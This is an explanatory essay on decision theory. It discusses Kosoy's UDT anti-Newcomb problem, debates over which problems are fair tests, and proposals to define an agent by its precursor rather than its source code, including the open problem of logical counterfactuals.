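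A drawback of the definition is that every player of this problem gets $1,000 under Kosoy's standard, though each could get at least $1,000,000 if XDT took one box. Manfred saw the choice of standard as a choice between judging XDT from logically before Omega fills the boxes and judging it from afterwards. Before, the most that anyone could get is $1,001,000, so an XDT agent that ends up with $1,000 has done badly. Afterwards, the most that anyone can get is $1,000. Kosoy replied that no precursor can change what XDT does, so no precursor could have had the $1,000,000.

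This sounds like the excuse CDT agents give in Newcomb's problem, that the million was never available to them. Kosoy can accept this excuse and still reject theirs, because in Newcomb's problem Omega simulates whatever the programmer writes, so she can get the million by writing a robot that takes one box. When Omega instead simulates a program chosen without her input, nothing she writes will fill the closed box.

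The distinction depends on information that the finished program for the world does not contain. Replacing `A` with `XDT` in the program for Newcomb's problem produces two calls to `XDT`. The same replacement in the problem where Omega always simulates XDT produces identical text. Yet Kosoy wants an XDT agent to take one box in the first problem and both in the second. To tell them apart, the agent has to know which of the two calls its precursor supplied. She adds in a footnote that if Omega's simulation involves the precursor, the problem becomes the ordinary Newcomb problem, and taking one box is right.

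This gives anyone who shares Manfred's view a reason to doubt Kosoy's standard. In both problems, the simulated agent is certain to match the XDT player, and an XDT player that takes both boxes is certain to find the closed one empty. Kosoy has to hold that the history of the simulated program matters even though the match is perfect.

### Which problems are fair tests?

In a comment on *Identity and quining in UDT*, KnaveOfAllTrades gave an extreme example of a problem that a decision theory need not solve. For any algorithm, we can imagine a world where a proton beam destroys every physical instance of that algorithm as soon as it starts to run. The algorithm does terribly there, but we learn nothing about how well it makes decisions. KnaveOfAllTrades suspected that the anti-Newcomb problem was the same trick, and suggested that a failure counts against an algorithm only if some other algorithm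 doesn't suffer in an analogous way, but did not define "analogous".

Kosoy replied that the proton-beam problem is not *decision-determined*, a term from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on TDT. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent decides or would decide, not on how it reaches the decision. The proton beam depends directly on the algorithm, since the agent dies before deciding anything. drnickbone had made the same distinction with a problem called Discrimination, in which Omega leaves the closed box empty if it detects that the player runs TDT. Kosoy thereby conceded that no theory is best on all problems, but she hoped that one might still be best on some reasonable class of problems, such as the decision-determined ones.

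Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, because Omega responds only to what the player will decide. *Action-determined* problems are a narrower class, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent actually does, not on anyone's prediction of it. Kosoy considers CDT optimal for action-determined problems and says UDT was supposed to be optimal for decision-determined ones.

The UDT anti-Newcomb problem passes the test for the wider class, because every player that takes one box gets $1,000,000 and every player that takes both gets $1,001,000, however they reach the decision. It also passes the stricter test, because Omega never examines the player. So the UDT agent loses to a CDT agent on the kind of problem that CDT handles well, although UDT was meant to handle those problems and others.

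Some readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* thought this exposed a gap in Yudkowsky's definition of fairness rather than in TDT. One argued that a TDT player faces a different problem from everyone else, because all other players know they are not in Omega's simulation and a TDT player can't. It lacks this information because of the theory it runs, not because of anything it decides, but the definition doesn't count that as unfair. Another reader wanted to change the definition so that it would, but didn't propose how.

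An adjusted definition would also have to count Newcomb's problem as fair, and drnickbone asked whether any intelligible definition does. If the objection to the anti-Newcomb problem is that Omega rewards an agent for running a worse theory, defenders of CDT have long made the same objection to Newcomb's problem.

drnickbone's last question was a practical one, whether agents are more likely to meet problems like Newcomb's, on which TDT succeeds, or problems of this sort. Kosoy offers little help with it. When Wei Dai asked what the UDT anti-Newcomb problem was supposed to be a model of, she answered that she'd had no specific realistic scenario in mind. She had devised it as a simple, semi-artificial illustration of what goes wrong when UDT relies on quining. The problem is therefore much better evidence about how UDT defines its agent than about how much money a UDT agent would lose in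 practice.

### Problems built to defeat any theory

Manfred had opened the comments with a broader objection. Omega can diagonalise against any algorithm, that is, use the algorithm's own answer to build a problem that makes that answer wrong. If every algorithm must lose somewhere, it is pointless to demand one that never loses, and UDT's loss is nothing special.

The anti-Newcomb problem does not support this by itself. If CDT or XDT replaces UDT in the problem, nobody gets more than $1,000, so no rival does better than the named theory. But Kosoy gave a stronger construction, which she called the diagonal problem. The agent chooses from a finite set of options. Omega simulates XDT and penalises the agent if and only if it makes the same choice as XDT. The problem is decision-determined, because an agent's payoff depends only on which option it picks. If XDT always picks the same option,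 an XDT agent is always penalised, and any other agent can avoid the penalty.

Kosoy's answer was to give XDT a source of random bits. Suppose there are *n* options and XDT picks each with probability 1/*n*. A player that picks option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ then matches the simulated XDT agent with probability *p*₁/*n* + *p*₂/*n* + … + *p*ₙ/*n*, which is 1/*n* because the *p*ᵢ add up to 1. Every player incurs the penalty equally often, so none does better than XDT. Kosoy gave up on deterministic agents, since none can be optimal on all decision-determined problems. The random bits must be independent of Omega's. If Omega could give its simulation the same bits as the player, an XDT player would match it every time.

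Another commenter, V_V, objected that Omega can predict probabilities as well as choices, and can penalise any particular distribution. Kosoy considered two such penalties. In the first, Omega runs copies of the player to measure its distribution, and penalises one distribution specified in advance. The player then knows which distribution to avoid and can use another. In the second, Omega measures XDT's distribution and penalises each player according to how likely XDT was to make the same choice. XDT can again pick uniformly, and all players then do equally well.

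Problem 2 in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which is three years older than this exchange, gets around the second answer. Omega presents ten numbered boxes, exactly one of which contains $1,000,000, and the player may take only one. Omega has already run many simulations of a TDT agent in this problem and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie.

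A TDT agent wins with the probability it gives to the box it is least likely to choose. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10, and it reaches 1/10 only if all ten are equal. The agent therefore picks a box uniformly at random. All ten boxes then tie for least likely, the money is in box 1, and every other agent can work this out and take box 1. The TDT agent wins an average of $100,000 and the others win $1,000,000. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's average would fall to $10,000.

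If Omega simulates XDT in place of TDT, random bits no longer fix the problem with Kosoy's standard. Whatever probabilities XDT uses, it wins at most one time in ten, while a program that always takes the right box wins every time, so no program can both be XDT and earn as much as its best rival. This result requires Omega to know the probabilities exactly. If Omega only counts how often XDT picks each box in a finite number of runs, the counts for an agent that chooses uniformly seldom tie when the number of runs is very large. The money then ends up in an almost random box, and knowing Omega's rule barely helps the rivals.

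Kosoy thought a hybrid of the two kinds of problem was trickier than the diagonal problem. In the hybrid, Omega runs many copies of the player to measure its distribution, does the same with XDT, and penalises the player if the two distributions closely match. An XDT player seems bound to match, because the XDT agent in Omega's other simulation adopts whatever distribution the player adopts.

In her solution, the precursor gives the agent a randomly generated "password" before Omega copies the agent. All of the copies share the password, and nothing else in the universe can read it. The agent can use it to avoid matching the XDT agent that Omega runs for comparison. For example, suppose there are ten options and the password is a random digit. All copies of the player pick the option with that number, while the XDT agent uses its own random digit, so the two match only one time in ten. A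 longer password could select among more distributions and make a match even rarer, provided Omega's test can tell those distributions apart.

V_V objected that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy disagreed, because Omega can still predict the player by running copies of it, and the copies have the password. Newcomb's problem therefore works as before, and the remaining class of problems is still much wider than the action-determined ones. She rules out problems in which Omega reads the password and passes it to the XDT agent in its other simulation. This exclusion is awkward, since an Omega with a complete copy of the player presumably has the password too. The solution also relies on more than the agent's decision theory, because the password comes from the precursor and distinguishes this successor from every other agent that follows XDT.

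A later problem does not require simulating the agent, and the agent cannot avoid it by randomising. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) describes an agent that must take exactly one of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. The agent knows all this.

If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while followers of a rival theory that recommends the opaque box get $2,000. If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and the rival's followers get $1,000 by taking the transparent one. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty, so an XDT agent gets nothing whenever it picks that box, while followers of a rival theory that requires the transparent box always get $1,000.

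Randomising fails because the contents depend on what XDT permits, not on the outcome of a particular draw. Suppose instead that Omega ran XDT once and put $2,000 in the opaque box unless XDT chose that box in that run. XDT could then pick each box with probability 1/2. The opaque box would be worth $1,000 on average, the same as the transparent one, so no player could do better than another. Kosoy's random bits therefore protect XDT when Omega samples its behaviour, but not when Omega reads its rules to see what they permit.

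Skalse argues that this problem is hard to dismiss as unfair. Whoever sets up the boxes doesn't need to know which theory the player follows, and the outcome depends only on which box the player takes. The usual defence of CDT in Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers get richer because they face better options, doesn't apply here, since the boxes contain the same amounts for every player. The problem also doesn't require a reliable predictor, only somebody who can compute what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to follow XDT.

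One reply is that XDT should recommend the transparent box, even though followers of some other theory will get more. Its own followers then get $1,000, whereas they would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. This is Manfred's standard, which compares only the things XDT itself might recommend. Kosoy's standard has no solution here, because whichever box XDT recommends, a precursor could have built something that earns more. But Manfred's standard has the odd consequence that the rational choice would depend on which theory one already follows, since a follower of the rival theory who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 has surely not chosen wrongly. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects that it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

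The other reply that Skalse considers plausible is that the two agents face different problems. They see the same boxes with the same contents, but if each knows which theory it follows, they have different beliefs about what the opaque box would contain given each choice. One could say that two agents face the same problem only if they assign the same probability to every proposition. The rival's extra $1,000 would then be no evidence against XDT. The same principle would protect UDT in the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, where a UDT player expects an empty closed box if it takes both and a CDT player expects a full one. However, it would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. If the players know their own theories well enough to predict their choices, they have different beliefs about the closed box, and one-boxers' leaving with a million would no longer count against CDT.

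## Defining the agent by its origin

Kosoy's remedy is to define the agent from the point of view of whoever builds it. Someone building a robot for the UDT anti-Newcomb problem wants it to take both boxes, and a robot that asks what its builder should have built will reach the same answer. The argument in *Identity and quining in UDT* takes only a few sentences and rests on three premises:

1. The builder knows where her agent runs.
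2. An agent that identifies itself by its source code alone discards that knowledge.
3. A rational builder would therefore write the agent's origin into its program.

Kosoy holds that the correct decision theory is the one a rational builder would give an agent. If she is right, an agent should identify itself by its origin.

The first premise is plainly true of a robot in a workshop. It is less obviously true of software that other people can copy, since someone who publishes a program doesn't know which machines will run it. But the argument only needs the builder to know that those machines will run whatever she writes, and she does know that. A stranger's program that happens to match hers is different, because it would stay the same if she wrote something else.

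The second premise needs careful reading, because a UDT agent has the universe program and so knows as much about the robot's location as the builder does. In the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, it can see that one run of its program fills the closed box and another controls the robot. It can't act on this difference because UDT, as defined in equation 1, only lets it suppose different outputs for its program, and each supposition changes both runs at once. One commenter thought this was the whole point of quining, since an agent that identifies with every run of its program can cooperate with its copies, and so thought the agent was right to ignore the difference. Kosoy replied that agents whose precursors are symmetric would still cooperate.

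The rival decision theories agree about what to build in the two Newcomb problems, so the third premise isn't circular there, even though what a rational builder does can depend on which theory is right. A CDT agent that builds the robot before Omega examines anything will build a one-boxer for Newcomb's problem, because its choice of program affects the prediction, and a two-boxer for the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, because its choice doesn't affect the prediction there.

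A UDT agent would build the same two robots. Its policy has one row for the input "build" and another for the input "boxes". In the anti-Newcomb problem, its best policy is to build a robot that takes both boxes when the input is "build" and to answer "one" when the input is "boxes". Omega's simulation then returns "one", so Omega fills the closed box and the robot collects $1,001,000. The two theories can still differ on what to build when something else in the world behaves as the builder does, such as a second builder that runs the same program.

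KnaveOfAllTrades's objection that the anti-Newcomb problem may be rigged also applies to the third premise. If the problem is rigged, a builder loses nothing important by leaving out the origin. Manfred objects that the builder should compare everything the correct theory might do. This objection applies to the step from the premises to the conclusion.

Kosoy gave another reason for bringing in the builder when Wei Dai asked what her problem modeled. UDT takes and returns a finite number of bits, whereas a realistic AI has continuous streams of input and output. She thought such an AI would need a formal description of its own hardware, and that a precursor was the natural way to introduce one.

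### The precursor as a program

To make the proposal exact, Kosoy adds a program *P*, the precursor, which takes no input and outputs the successor's program. So *P*() is the successor's program, and *P*()(*j*) is what the successor outputs on the input *j*. The universe program *U* still takes no input and returns the utility. In Newcomb's problem, it now begins by running *P* to find out what the robot's program is:

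```
def U():
    robot = P()
    closed_box = 1000000 if robot("boxes") == "one" else 0
    if robot("boxes") == "one":
        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
```

For the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, one replaces `robot` with `UDT` in the line that fills the closed box and leaves the rest alone.

*P* actually outputs *A*, the successor doing the reasoning, and *A* asks what would have happened if *P* had output something else. Another commenter, jessicat, summarised the idea as asking what agent a UDT agent would design and then doing what that agent does. Kosoy said this sounded about right.

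Equation 2 is the smallest change to equation 1 that brings in the precursor. It replaces *A*(*j*) with *P*()(*j*):

```
(2)  A(i) := ( argmax_{f: I → O}  E[ U() | ∀ j ∈ I: P()(j) = f(j) ] )(i)
```

The successor looks for the policy that would yield the most utility if its precursor had output a program with that policy. It then follows that policy on the input it has received.

Kosoy points out that equation 2 avoids quining because the successor needs the text of *P*, not its own. But the text of *P* still has to come from somewhere. If *P* supplies it, *P* has to output a program that contains *P*'s own text. This takes the same kind of construction as quining, so the self-reference moves from the successor to the precursor.

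An agent that follows equation 2 takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because a program that takes one box yields $1,000,000 and a program that takes both yields $1,000. In the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, the agent can treat the simulated UDT agent's choice as independent of what *P* outputs. The closed box is then full either way, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Equation 2 therefore already solves the problem Kosoy began with.

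### How the correlation returns

Equation 2 can fail when Omega simulates equation 2 itself. Kosoy says that the agent should then take both boxes and leave with $1,000, as the correct theory would when Omega simulates the correct theory, but that it might take only one box.

Let *m*₁ be the probability that the simulated agent takes one box if the successor takes one box, and *m*₂ the probability that it takes one box if the successor takes both. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*m*₁, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*m*₂ + 1,000. The successor therefore takes both boxes if *m*₁ − *m*₂ is below 0.001, and one box if it is above 0.001. In Newcomb's problem the difference is 1, because the simulated agent always matches the player.

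Unlike in Newcomb's problem, Omega runs equation 2 directly here, without running *P*. But the successor has only limited computing power and is uncertain what *P* outputs, and it may suspect that *P* outputs an agent that follows equation 2. Let *q* be the probability that it gives to this, and assume for simplicity that *q* is the same whichever choice the successor supposes. If the suspicion is right, the successor and the simulated agent run the same program and make the same choice. If it is wrong, the two are unrelated, and the simulated agent takes one box with some probability *m* either way. This gives:

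*m*₁ = *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*

*m*₂ = (1 − *q*)*m*

The difference is *q*, so the successor takes one box if its suspicion is even slightly above one in a thousand. For example, if *q* is 0.01 and *m* is 0.5, taking one box is worth $505,000 and taking both is worth $496,000.

The suspicion is correct, because *P* does output an agent that follows equation 2. With very little computing power, the successor might never suspect this, and would take both boxes. If it had enough computing power to be certain that *P*() is *A*, supposing something about *P*()'s output would be the same as supposing it about *A*'s output, and equation 2 would become equation 1. So the better the agent understands its origin, the closer equation 2 comes to identifying the agent by its source code.

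One-boxing is a failure here only by Kosoy's standard. The precursor gets $1,000,000 but could have had $1,001,000 by building a robot that always takes both boxes. Anyone who shares Manfred's view of the problem will see nothing to fix.

### Imagining a lookup table

Kosoy's repair is to have the successor imagine that *P* output a lookup table, which is a program with all its answers written into it in advance. For Newcomb's problem, a table needs only one row, such as "on the input *boxes*, answer *both*". If LUT(*f*) is the lookup table for the policy *f*, the new rule is:

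```
(3)  A(i) := ( argmax_{f: I → O}  E[ U() | P() = LUT(f) ] )(i)
```

Under equation 2, the successor supposes that *P* output some program that takes one box, which might be equation 2 itself. Under equation 3, it supposes that *P* output one particular text. A table does no reasoning, so it can't be an agent that follows equation 3. This makes *q* 0 under either supposition, so the successor's suspicion about what *P* really outputs has no effect. If Omega simulates equation 3, supposing that *P* output a table with the answer "both" gives the successor no evident reason to think that the simulated agent would also answer "both". If it sees no other connection, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are equal, and it takes both boxes.

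Here is what an agent that follows equation 3 expects from each table, where *m* is the probability it gives to the simulated agent's taking one box:

| | Table answers "one" | Table answers "both" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box |
| Omega simulates UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| Omega simulates equation 3 | 1,000,000*m* | 1,000,000*m* + 1,000 | Both boxes |

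In Newcomb's problem, Omega and the robot both consult the table that *P* is supposed to have output, so the prediction and the choice change together. When Omega simulates UDT, only the choice depends on the table. In the last row, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *m* is. The simulated agent follows the same equation and also takes both, so the successor leaves with $1,000.

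The repair is less secure than it looks in the table, because equation 3 doesn't guarantee that *m*₁ equals *m*₂. Suppose *P* reasons carefully, as the simulated agent does. If *P* had output a table that takes one box, that might be a sign that careful reasoning favours one box, and so that the simulated agent would take one box too. A difference of just over 0.001 between *m*₁ and *m*₂ would bring one-boxing back. Whether the successor should draw this inference depends on how it assigns probabilities under logical uncertainty, which Kosoy's equations don't specify. One reader told her that people could therefore argue about what her agents would do but couldn't prove it, and urged her to work with fully specified models. She agreed that this would be best.

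Lookup tables also quickly become too large. A robot whose only input is a black-and-white image of a million pixels has 2 to the power of a million possible inputs, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Kosoy says it makes no sense to search through such tables, or to imagine one running on the agent's hardware. She says equation 1 has the same problem, since it searches through the same policies.

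### Programs in place of tables

A short program can replace a huge table. "Take both boxes, whatever the image shows" is a single instruction, although the corresponding table has a row for every image. Equation 4 therefore lets the successor search through programs, written π, instead of policies:

```
(4)  A(i) := ( argmax_π  E[ U() | P() = π ] )(i)
```

One of these programs is equation 4 itself, so the correlation that the tables removed might seem to come back. It doesn't, as long as the successor's estimate of what Omega's simulation does stays the same whichever program it imagines. Suppose Omega simulates equation 4, and the successor gives probability *m* to the simulated agent's taking one box. Three of the programs it has to compare are:

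| What *P* is supposed to have output | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| "Always take one box" | 1,000,000*m* |
| "Always take both boxes" | 1,000,000*m* + 1,000 |
| Equation 4 | 1,000,000*m* + 1,000(1 − *m*) |

In the last row, the successor always matches the simulated agent, so it gets $1,000,000 if both take one box and $1,000 if both take two. "Always take both boxes" is better unless *m* is 0, in which case they tie. The possibility that *P* output the simulated program affects the value of only one program among many here, whereas in equation 2 it affected the value of one-boxing as a whole.

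The tie illustrates a problem that Kosoy found with equation 4. The best program may be equation 4 itself. The successor chooses a program and then runs it on the input. If it chooses equation 4, it has to search for the best program again, which leads back to equation 4, so it never answers.

To prevent this, Kosoy gives the successor a time limit *T*. It spends a part of that time, *T*₁, on the search, and the rest on running the program it has chosen:

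```
(4′)  A(i) := ( argmax_π  E[ U() | P() = S_T1(π) ] )(i)
```

Here S_T1(π) is a program that waits for time *T*₁ and then runs π for the remaining time. The wait makes the imagined program as slow as the real successor, which can't respond until its search is over. Suppose a robot has 10 seconds to respond and spends 8 of them searching. Any program it considers must then produce its answer in 2 seconds. Equation 4′ needs 8 seconds for its own search, so it would give no answer and would be a poor choice. This prevents the endless loop, but it also prevents the robot from using a program that needs 3 seconds.

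The larger problem is that the robot ignores its actual input for the first 8 seconds. It spends that time looking for a program that would respond well to any input, even if a ball is flying towards its camera. Kosoy calls this inefficient and notes that the original UDT has the same fault. She nevertheless came to see one argument for equation 4′ over the others. Because π can be a UDT agent, a successor that follows equation 4′ can cooperate with ordinary UDT agents, and the other equations do not seem to allow this. She also said that π should be allowed to use random bits, which she needs for the diagonal problem.

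### One input at a time

The obvious way to save time is to look at the input first and work out a response only to that. Equation 5 does this:

```
(5)  A(i) := argmax_{o ∈ O}  E[ U() | P() ∈ F_{i,o} ]
```

F_{i,o} is the set of programs that begin with the instruction "if the input is *i*, output *o* and stop", whatever comes after it. With two possible outputs, the successor now compares only two options, however many inputs it might have received, and it needs no quining. Equation 5 also keeps the benefit of the lookup table, because an agent that follows it doesn't begin with a ready-made answer to "boxes". Supposing that *P* output a program that begins with such an answer therefore means supposing that *P* output a different program.

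Kosoy warns that an agent will fail a large class of decision problems if it ignores the inputs it might have received. Counterfactual mugging, at least in its simple form, isn't one of them. The successor that sees heads still averages over both results of the coin toss, and Omega's payment on tails depends on how the successor would respond to heads, so the successor pays, as a UDT agent does.

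Equation 5 fails when the best response to one input depends on the response to another. Suppose two robots run *P*'s program. One receives the input "red" and the other "blue", and each must press a left or a right button. Their programmer gets $100 if they press different buttons and nothing otherwise. An agent that chooses a whole policy can choose "left on red, right on blue". An agent that follows equation 5 and sees red has to guess what the same program does on blue, and the equation provides very little basis for that guess. If it thinks the other robot is equally likely to press either button, each of its own options has an expected value of $50. If both robots break such ties by pressing left, the programmer gets nothing.

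Equation 6 fills the gap by bringing quining back:

```
(6)  A(i) := argmax_{o ∈ O}  E[ U() | P() = F̂_{i,o}(A) ]
```

F̂_{i,o}(*A*) is the successor's own program with the instruction "if the input is *i*, output *o* and stop" added at the top. The successor now supposes that its precursor output this modified program. So the robot that sees red knows which program will respond to blue, and knows that this program has the same goal and takes the robot that sees red into account in turn.

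It is unclear whether the robots would then press different buttons, since each has to work out what the other will do while the other does the same. Kosoy's argument for equation 6 depends on a claim that supporters of UDT often make, that logical uncertainty lets agents in separate universes settle on an outcome that no alternative would improve for one without harming another. If that is true, she argues, agents with the same goal should find it easy to do so. A single agent that receives one of two inputs is in much the same position as two agents with the same goal and no input. She said that she and others hoped for this cooperation but couldn't prove it would happen. The same argument implies that UDT doesn't need to choose whole policies, but Wei Dai had changed UDT in 2010 so that it did.

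In equation 6, the agent uses its source code only to work out how its program would respond to other inputs, not to identify itself. If Omega simulates equation 6, it runs *A* without the added instruction. Supposing that *P* output the altered program changes what the robot does but not necessarily what the simulated agent does, so the successor can still take both boxes. Agents that can't read their own source code can't use equation 6, and Kosoy directs them in a footnote to equation 3, 4′ or 5.

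### Supposing what is false

All of these equations require the successor to consider what would happen if *P* had output something it doesn't output. Manfred thought this was the real problem. In the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*, he wrote that logical implication was the wrong tool, that everyone was still waiting for a reasonable theory of *logical counterfactuals*, and that equations 3, 4′ and probably 5 did nothing to provide one.

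A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a mathematical falsehood were true. Soares and Fallenstein call such claims "counterpossibles" and agree that decision theory needs an account of them. Kosoy's *P* takes no input, so its output is as fixed as a digit of pi, and "*P* output a lookup table" is a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that anything follows from such a falsehood, so its objection applies to *P* as much as to *A*.

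Making the precursor a human programmer does not avoid the problem in Kosoy's formal set-up. The programmer would be part of *U*, which also takes no input, so "she wrote a different program" would again be mathematically false, not just historically false.

Probabilities avoid the contradiction only while the agent is uncertain. The expected utility given a supposition *C* is the part of the expected utility that comes from cases where *C* holds, divided by the probability of *C*. If the agent knows that *C* is false, this means dividing zero by zero. This is less of a problem for equation 1, because an agent can't learn its decision in advance by running its own code. Wei Dai pointed out that a successor can learn what its precursor output. If it has more computing power than *P*, it can run *P*. It would then know that all but one of its suppositions are false. In equation 3, all of them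 would be false, because *P* doesn't output a table. Wei Dai had hoped that decision theory wouldn't need a rule for suppositions known to be false.

Kosoy's first reply was that any method that solves *logical counterfactual mugging* should also handle this. In that problem, Omega replaces the coin toss with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit) describes the puzzle. An agent too weak to compute the digit should agree to pay, as with an ordinary coin, but an agent to which the answer is as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. Yet if the weak agent writes the strong agent's program, it will want the strong agent to pay.

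A solution would presumably have the strong agent keep reasoning as if it had its builder's uncertainty. A successor that did this would treat the output of *P* as uncertain, because *P* can't find out its own output by simulating itself. Kosoy suggested that the successor could calculate expected utilities with only as much computing power as its precursor had, and use the rest to search through more options and, in equation 4′, to run the program it chooses. She added that she needed to think more about this.

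Kosoy thought the same limit might help an agent that is more powerful than the predictor it faces. Such an agent can compute the prediction and then seems to have no reason to take only one box, so a predictor that foresees this leaves the closed box empty. If the predictor is at least as powerful as the precursor, a successor with the limit can't compute the prediction before choosing. She suggested that the successor would then do well to choose, as its π in equation 4′, a UDT agent that is symmetric to the predictor.

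Even if every probability stays above zero, the agent's estimates can be wrong and never get corrected. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example with an agent that outputs either 5 or 10 and receives that many dollars. It gets its estimates from a *logical inductor*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that works like a betting market, where the price of a bet on a statement is the statement's probability. Suppose a trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent will get almost nothing if it outputs 10. The agent relies on the resulting estimate and outputs 5. Because the bet only applied if the agent output 10, it is never settled, and the trader loses no money for being wrong.

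In this example, the agent at least gets an accurate estimate for the option it takes. An agent that follows equation 3 has a worse problem. *P* never outputs a table, so all the bets about what would happen if it did are never settled.

A simple way to give equation 3 a definite meaning is to replace `P()` in the universe program with the table and run the result. In Newcomb's problem, this gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, without any logical probabilities. But it changes only the places where `P()` appears. If a second builder reasons exactly as *P* does but appears in *U* under another name, its robot stays the same. Kosoy wants the supposition about one precursor to carry over to the other, which is how she answered the commenter who worried about cooperation. She therefore needs the conditional probabilities, which require the theory that Manfred said was missing.

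She replied to Manfred that there was "more than one remaining problem". She expected the right approach to logical counterfactuals to come from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. She had already found faults in her first attempt at such an approach and thought she saw how to fix them. She conceded to another critic that the logical expectations in her equations were so far mostly wishful thinking. But she saw a benefit in working on how to use logical probabilities as well as how to define them, because trying to use them could reveal what properties they should have.

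The difference between equations 2 and 3 supports Kosoy's claim that there are two problems. Both equations rely on the same undefined expectations, but only equation 2 makes *P*'s actual output relevant to the choice. It therefore matters which falsehood an agent supposes, and a theory of logical counterfactuals wouldn't by itself determine which one it should suppose. But Manfred is right that the repair depends on such a theory, because without one nobody can prove that an agent that follows equation 3 keeps *m*₁ and *m*₂ close enough together.

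People still disagree about how far off a theory of logical counterfactuals is. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls the problem "mostly settled", if some of the mathematics works out, and lists questions ready for others to work on. Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues against logical counterfactuals altogether. In her example, you learn that you are a robot with source code *A*, and you take action X. Later you simulate *A* and find that it outputs X, as it had to. Asking what would have happened if you had taken action Y seems to require a world in which *A* outputs something it can't.

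One of Taylor's two alternatives is that there are no counterfactuals. The other is to let your choice of policy affect what you expect your source code to be, so that if you had taken Y, your source code would have been different. This is close to identity by origin, since a robot with different source code is one whose precursor output a different program. Taylor later said that the idea works less well than she had thought.

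## What counts as the origin

Identifying an agent by its origin leaves open which origin counts, because most agents have several possible precursors. Kosoy names two in *Identity and quining in UDT*: the programmer, and the agent as it was before its latest self-modification. An agent that has rewritten itself ten times also has nine older versions, and the people who taught its programmer to program are possible precursors too.

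In *Understanding Trust*, Demski distinguishes an agent at the moment of a single decision from an agent over time, which is a collection of such moments that we group into one identity. Kosoy's equations require choosing one item from this history as *P*, the precursor program, and the choice can change what the agent does.

### An example where the candidates disagree

On Monday, Omega copies version 1 of a robot's program. On Tuesday, version 1 rewrites itself as version 2. On Wednesday, version 2 plays Newcomb's problem. To decide what to put in the closed box, Omega has asked its copy of version 1 how many boxes it would take, without letting the copy rewrite itself first.

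If version 2 treats version 1 as its precursor, it considers what version 1 should have written on Tuesday. Nothing version 1 wrote then could change how Monday's copy answers. As long as version 2 sees no other connection between the two, it takes both boxes.

If version 2 treats the programmer as its precursor, it works out what she should have written. Under equation 3, it calculates what would happen if she had written a lookup table. A table that only answers the question about the boxes never rewrites itself, so the same table answers Omega and plays on Wednesday. The answer "one" yields $1,000,000 and "both" yields $1,000, so version 2 takes one box.

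The candidates again give the same answer if Omega lets its copy rewrite itself before asking. Kosoy wrote in the comments that matching one's copy is rational when Omega has copied the precursor and used that copy to create a copy of the successor. Version 2 then takes one box even if its precursor is version 1.

| Version 2's precursor | Omega asks the copy of version 1 | Omega lets the copy rewrite itself first |
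|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Both boxes, $1,001,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |
| The programmer | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |

The payoffs assume that version 1, whose own precursor is the programmer, would answer "one".

Kosoy can treat the two rewrites in the right-hand column as linked because *P* is a program. If we suppose that *P* output something else, we suppose it everywhere *P* runs, including inside Omega's simulation. So although the successor doesn't identify itself by its source code, the equations still identify its precursor that way.

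The programmer herself would prefer the $1,001,000. Her best plan is a version 1 that answers "one" and then rewrites itself as a robot that takes both boxes. Equation 3 doesn't include this plan because a table can't rewrite itself. An agent that treats the programmer as its precursor would need to work out how her best program would answer on Monday and what it would have become by Wednesday.

In a longer chain of versions, the agent's choice depends on whether its precursor produced the next version before or after Omega made its copy. Suppose Omega copies version 2 and asks the copy about the boxes, and the original then rewrites itself as version 3. Version 3 takes both boxes if it treats version 2 as its precursor, but it takes only one if it treats version 1 as its precursor, because a different output from version 1 would have given Omega a different program to copy.

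Moving the origin further back makes more of the world vary with the agent's choice. In the lever puzzle, a robot that treats its programmer as its precursor doesn't pull the lever when the stranger's program matches only by coincidence. Suppose both programmers copied their programs from the same teacher's lesson. A robot that treats the teacher as its precursor imagines both programs changing together, so it pulls the lever. Its programmer would have been $10 better off if the program had departed from the lesson.

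Kosoy later used the word "precursor" more broadly, in a proposal for making an AI serve its user's goals. In that proposal, a precursor is any agent that could have stopped the AI's program from running. The person who pressed the start button qualifies. Her cat might also qualify, because it could have gnawed through the power cable, and so might distant aliens, who could have invaded long ago. Kosoy suggests identifying the user as the precursor that can affect the AI, and be affected by it, with the least delay. This test wouldn't settle the question of identity, since the person nearest the machine may not have written its program.

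### How much an origin may vary

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a thing could not have had a different origin. On his view, a table made from a particular piece of wood could not have been made from ice, although someone could have made a similar table from ice. The thesis rests largely on intuition. Robertson, in *Modal Paradox*, attributes its popularity partly to the strength of Kripke's own intuition. In the preface to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke denied that he had set out to prove the thesis rigorously from his theory of reference alone. Kripke asks what a thing could have been like while remaining the same thing, whereas Kosoy asks what an agent should imagine being different when it compares its options, and one could accept either view without the other.

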